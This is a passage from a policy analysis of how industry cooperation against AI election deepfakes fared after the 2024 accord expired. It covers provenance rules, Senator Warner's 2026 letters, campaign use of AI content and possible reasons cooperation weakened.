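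The new duties are weakest for the platforms, where the upload tests found so many failures. Article 50 covers those who make or use AI systems, not sites that merely host other people's videos. California will require large platforms to make provenance information "conspicuously available" to users. The statute sets the start date at 1 January 2027, although the Post reported 2026.

The EU has also gone further than the accord on sharing between companies. By the end of July, about 190 organisations had signed its voluntary code of practice on AI content, and 82 had signed the section under which AI providers promise a free detector. As IPTC (2026) explains, those providers must also make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can pass queries to the right company's detector, or put a public marker in each file that shows which detector to use. The accord's Commitment 5 asked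 companies only to explore such a route and set no date for building one.

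## Did the cooperation continue after 2024?

The cooperation partly continued, mostly outside the accord. OpenAI added Google's watermark to its images in May 2026, after both companies' duties under the accord had ended, so companies could share tools without it. Indirect evidence suggests that the companies still had no general channel for warnings about particular fakes in March 2026.

### What became of the accord

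The accord expired eight weeks after its biggest test, the United States election on 5 November 2024. The signatories had already published their joint update in September. A company would probably have needed until 2025 to give a full account of the campaign's last weeks, and by then the signatories' promise to be open about their work no longer applied.

Nobody seems to have renewed the accord by mid-2026. On 17 June, in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), civil society groups asked technology executives to commit to it for future elections. They probably would not have asked if the companies had already extended it. Three months earlier, Warner had referred to the accord by its 2024 title and mentioned no successor. Some of the companies may still have had a private understanding, but outsiders could not have held them to it.

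The accord could still have effects after it expired. Warner counted it and C2PA among "some of the only meaningful interventions" against manipulated media before the 2026 midterms, though he called such voluntary efforts imperfect and no substitute for federal law. This is easy to believe of C2PA, since software that reads Content Credentials keeps working after the pledge expires, but harder to believe of incident response, which depends on staff who know whom to call at a rival company and have a reason to do it.

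The 2024 text, even if renewed, would also have left out much of what people worried about by 2026. In their June letter, Verified Voting and the other groups warned that automated attacks could threaten election security and that chatbots could give voters wrong information. The accord does not cover chatbots' written answers. The groups also thanked companies for training election officials in security.

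### Warner's second request

Warner's letter of 16 March 2026 is the best evidence on whether the companies had built a way to share information, because he had asked many of them about it two years before. *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) lists 17 recipients. Nine had signed the accord: Adobe, Anthropic, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Snap and TikTok. The other eight were Bluesky, Canva, Cohere, Midjourney, Pinterest, Reddit, Synthesia and xAI.

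The new list was probably a better one for the purpose, since it added Midjourney and left out companies such as Arm. Warner also changed what he asked for:

| | May 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | Every signatory | 17 companies, nine of them signatories |
| Sharing between platforms | Asked how it currently stood | Urged platforms to "initiate" it |
| Database of harmful content | One common database for the companies | A public database kept by each platform |
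| Response requested | Answers within ten days | A public commitment, with no deadline |

The item on sharing closely follows the ninth question of 2024, except for the word "initiate", which suggests that Warner thought the sharing had not yet begun. He was well placed to know, since he was vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee and had received the signatories' replies in 2024.

Warner's use of "initiate" is only limited evidence that the companies weren't already cooperating, though. He sent the same requests to all 17 companies, eight of which had never signed the accord, and some were already doing part of what he asked. His first request to the makers of AI generators was to attach content credentials to their output, which Adobe and OpenAI already did. He may have meant "initiate" mainly for newcomers such as Pinterest and Reddit. Two companies could also have had a private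 arrangement that he didn't know about or thought too narrow to count. The letter is therefore decent evidence that no general mechanism existed, but weak evidence against smaller ones.

In 2024 Warner had put his questions about sharing only to the companies that distribute content. This time he corrected that by also asking the makers of generators to share their detection methods or internal classifiers "through trusted channels" with platforms, other toolmakers and trustworthy news organisations, which would keep the detectors away from attackers. He also wanted generator makers to set up rapid-response channels where independent media and civil society groups could check suspect files.

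If a voice-cloning company discovered that a customer was impersonating a candidate, Warner wanted it to contact the victim promptly. He did not ask it to alert the platforms where the clip might spread, though that would have been the most direct warning. The information-sharing mechanisms he proposed were only "between platforms".

Warner's new version of the database was more realistic because platforms would not have to agree on what counts as deception. Each would publish the manipulated media that broke its own rules, and competitors could still compare those items with their own uploads. However, a public archive can expose more people to a fake. Warner asked for privacy and safety features to limit further harm to victims.

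Warner asked the companies no direct questions in 2026, so they could stay silent without visibly refusing anything. Companies did respond that year to an inquiry on a related subject. On 13 May, Representatives Mike Lawler, a Republican, and Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, wrote to seven AI companies, six of them signatories, about political bias, misinformation and unreliable sources in language models, according to *Lawler, Gottheimer Press for Accountability From AI Companies Ahead of 2026 Elections* (Office of Rep. Mike Lawler, 2026). In a later letter to federal agencies, also published by Lawler's office, lawmakers wrote that the companies' responses, apparently to this inquiry, had convinced them that industry could "curb certain abuses" but that the problem needed "a more coordinated public response". The lawmakers were judging AI and election information in general, so their conclusion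 is weak evidence about whether companies were exchanging data on deepfakes.

### The campaigns' own AI content

The companies faced a different problem in 2026, because much of the AI content came from the campaigns themselves. A week before Warner's March letter, the National Republican Senatorial Committee released AI-generated videos of a sitting senator and a Senate candidate. Axios' *Democrats eye 2027 crackdown on AI in election ads* (2026) describes a Kentucky ad, billed as satire, that used fake videos to accuse Representative Thomas Massie of being in a "throuple" with two Democratic congresswomen.

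Technical signals help less when a party committee posts a fake under its own name, because platforms already know the source and a hash would only help them find copies. Platforms still have to decide whether the video is deceptive, and the accord left that decision to each company.

The best figures on how widely campaigns use AI come from *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026). The study covers 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office in the United States between 2023 and 2025, and draws on 8,171 campaign websites, 4,246 X accounts and 2,076 campaign emails. The researchers ran AI detectors on the text and images, then checked whether campaigns disclosed their use of AI.

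Detectable AI content rose significantly over the period, and the campaigns that used it often did not disclose it. Challengers produced more of it than incumbents. Candidates in states that ban deceptive AI content or require labels on it did not produce measurably less AI content overall, although Gueorguieva and colleagues found modestly lower use in federal races in those states. This is a weak test of the laws because most of them cover only "materially deceptive" content, which excludes uses such as polishing a policy page with a chatbot.

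The same distinction limits the study's value as evidence about election deepfakes. The study includes ordinary AI-written text but not video, ends before the midterm year, and relies on detectors that make mistakes. It is good evidence that AI became a routine campaign tool and that campaigns often didn't tell voters they were using it, but the results don't show how many campaigns tried to deceive anyone.

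The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, estimated that sponsors had spent nearly $80 million broadcasting AI ads in the 2026 midterm cycle, according to Gueorguieva and colleagues. The estimate includes ads that did not deceive anyone.

Gueorguieva and colleagues make one recommendation close to the accord's original idea. They want collaboration to improve how platforms disclose AI content, because social media posts often lack metadata and watermarks and are hard for detectors to judge. If a campaign doesn't disclose that it used AI, a mark added by the generator may be the easiest way for a platform to find out. Sharing could therefore still help with campaign ads, even when everybody knows who posted them.

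### "Backsliding" before the midterms

In October, 13 days before the vote, Warner told reporters that he had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 of the largest technology companies. "They have hugely failed at this," he said, referring to what he described as their promise to take down or clearly label AI-made election fakes (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*).

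This was probably the letter he signed with Senator Alex Padilla and Representatives Jim Himes and Joe Morelle, all senior Democrats on committees that oversee intelligence or elections. They urged the companies to strengthen their election security efforts in the final days rather than cut them, according to Padilla's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 20 October that the lawmakers warned of "backsliding" and wanted better safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content.

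Warner's accusation needs some care because he was running for re-election and all four lawmakers belonged to the same party. If he had the accord in mind, he was also holding the companies to more than they promised in Munich, where they agreed only to deal appropriately with the fakes they found, not to remove or label every one. His complaint about labels fits the results of the March 2026 upload tests. But labelling and sharing are separate commitments, and a company that labels poorly could still share tools and information well.

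The timing also limited what the letter could achieve. Two weeks before an election, companies can reassign staff or agree on whom to call about a suspect clip, but they can't realistically design a common database, settle its rules and connect it to their systems.

In an August letter, 18 lawmakers led by Representative Kevin Mullin objected that Meta had discontinued its third-party fact-checking programme (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Lawmakers Raise Concerns Around Social Media Deepfakes, Meta’s Rollback of Election Safeguards*, 2026). They also raised concerns about the automation of Meta's risk reviews and the spread of AI-generated content on its platforms (Jackson, *Bay Area Lawmakers Call Meta’s Content Moderation ‘Inadequate’ Ahead of 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

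One of the lawmakers' examples was an Irish deepfake made to look like a news bulletin. It falsely depicted the candidate Catherine Connolly days before the presidential election of October 2025, according to the letter that the Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin (2026) published. The deepfake closely fits the accord's definition of deceptive AI election content, but it appeared almost ten months after Commitment 5 ended.

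### What may have weakened cooperation

It is hard to say whether cooperation on alerts declined after 2024, because the companies reported so little of it that year. Cooperation on watermarks and credentials clearly grew, but several things that had supported a joint response to fakes weakened.

The accord's expiry is the simplest explanation. While the accord was in force, Warner and the Brennan Center could ask every signatory how it was keeping the same promise. After it expired, a company could fairly answer that its commitment had ended. But expiry can't explain why the signatories built no common channel in 2024, when all eight commitments were in force.

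In his March letter, Warner argued that "an abrupt pullback in federal resources" made it more important for industry, state and local governments, and civil society to work together against manipulated media. Democrats were still complaining about the pullback in September, when they pressed the Department of Homeland Security to help election officials counter cyber threats and disinformation (McLaughlin, 2026, *Democrats demand Homeland Security officials fund election security ahead of midterms*).

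A 2024 statement on Russian influence efforts shows what federal agencies could contribute. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued it jointly four days before the vote. Warner later drew on it when he recalled that Russian-attributed actors had used manipulated media to denigrate a vice-presidential candidate. Such a statement gives every platform the same information at once, from agencies with access to intelligence that companies lack. Without it, each platform has to investigate alone or trust a competitor's judgement. Still, the pullback explains the loss of a government partner better than it explains silence between companies, since Meta can send TikTok a hash without the FBI's help.

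Cuts inside the companies could also affect cooperation. Mullin and his colleagues linked Meta's decision to end fact-checking to the risk from deepfakes, but they were concerned with how well Meta protected its own users. An effect on other companies is an inference, but a reasonable one, because a fact-checker who debunks a clip for one platform often publishes the finding, and rivals can then act on it without any agreement between them. TikTok, for example, had planned to use fact-checkers' alerts. When a company as large as Meta stops paying for this work, other platforms may also lose some of those warnings.
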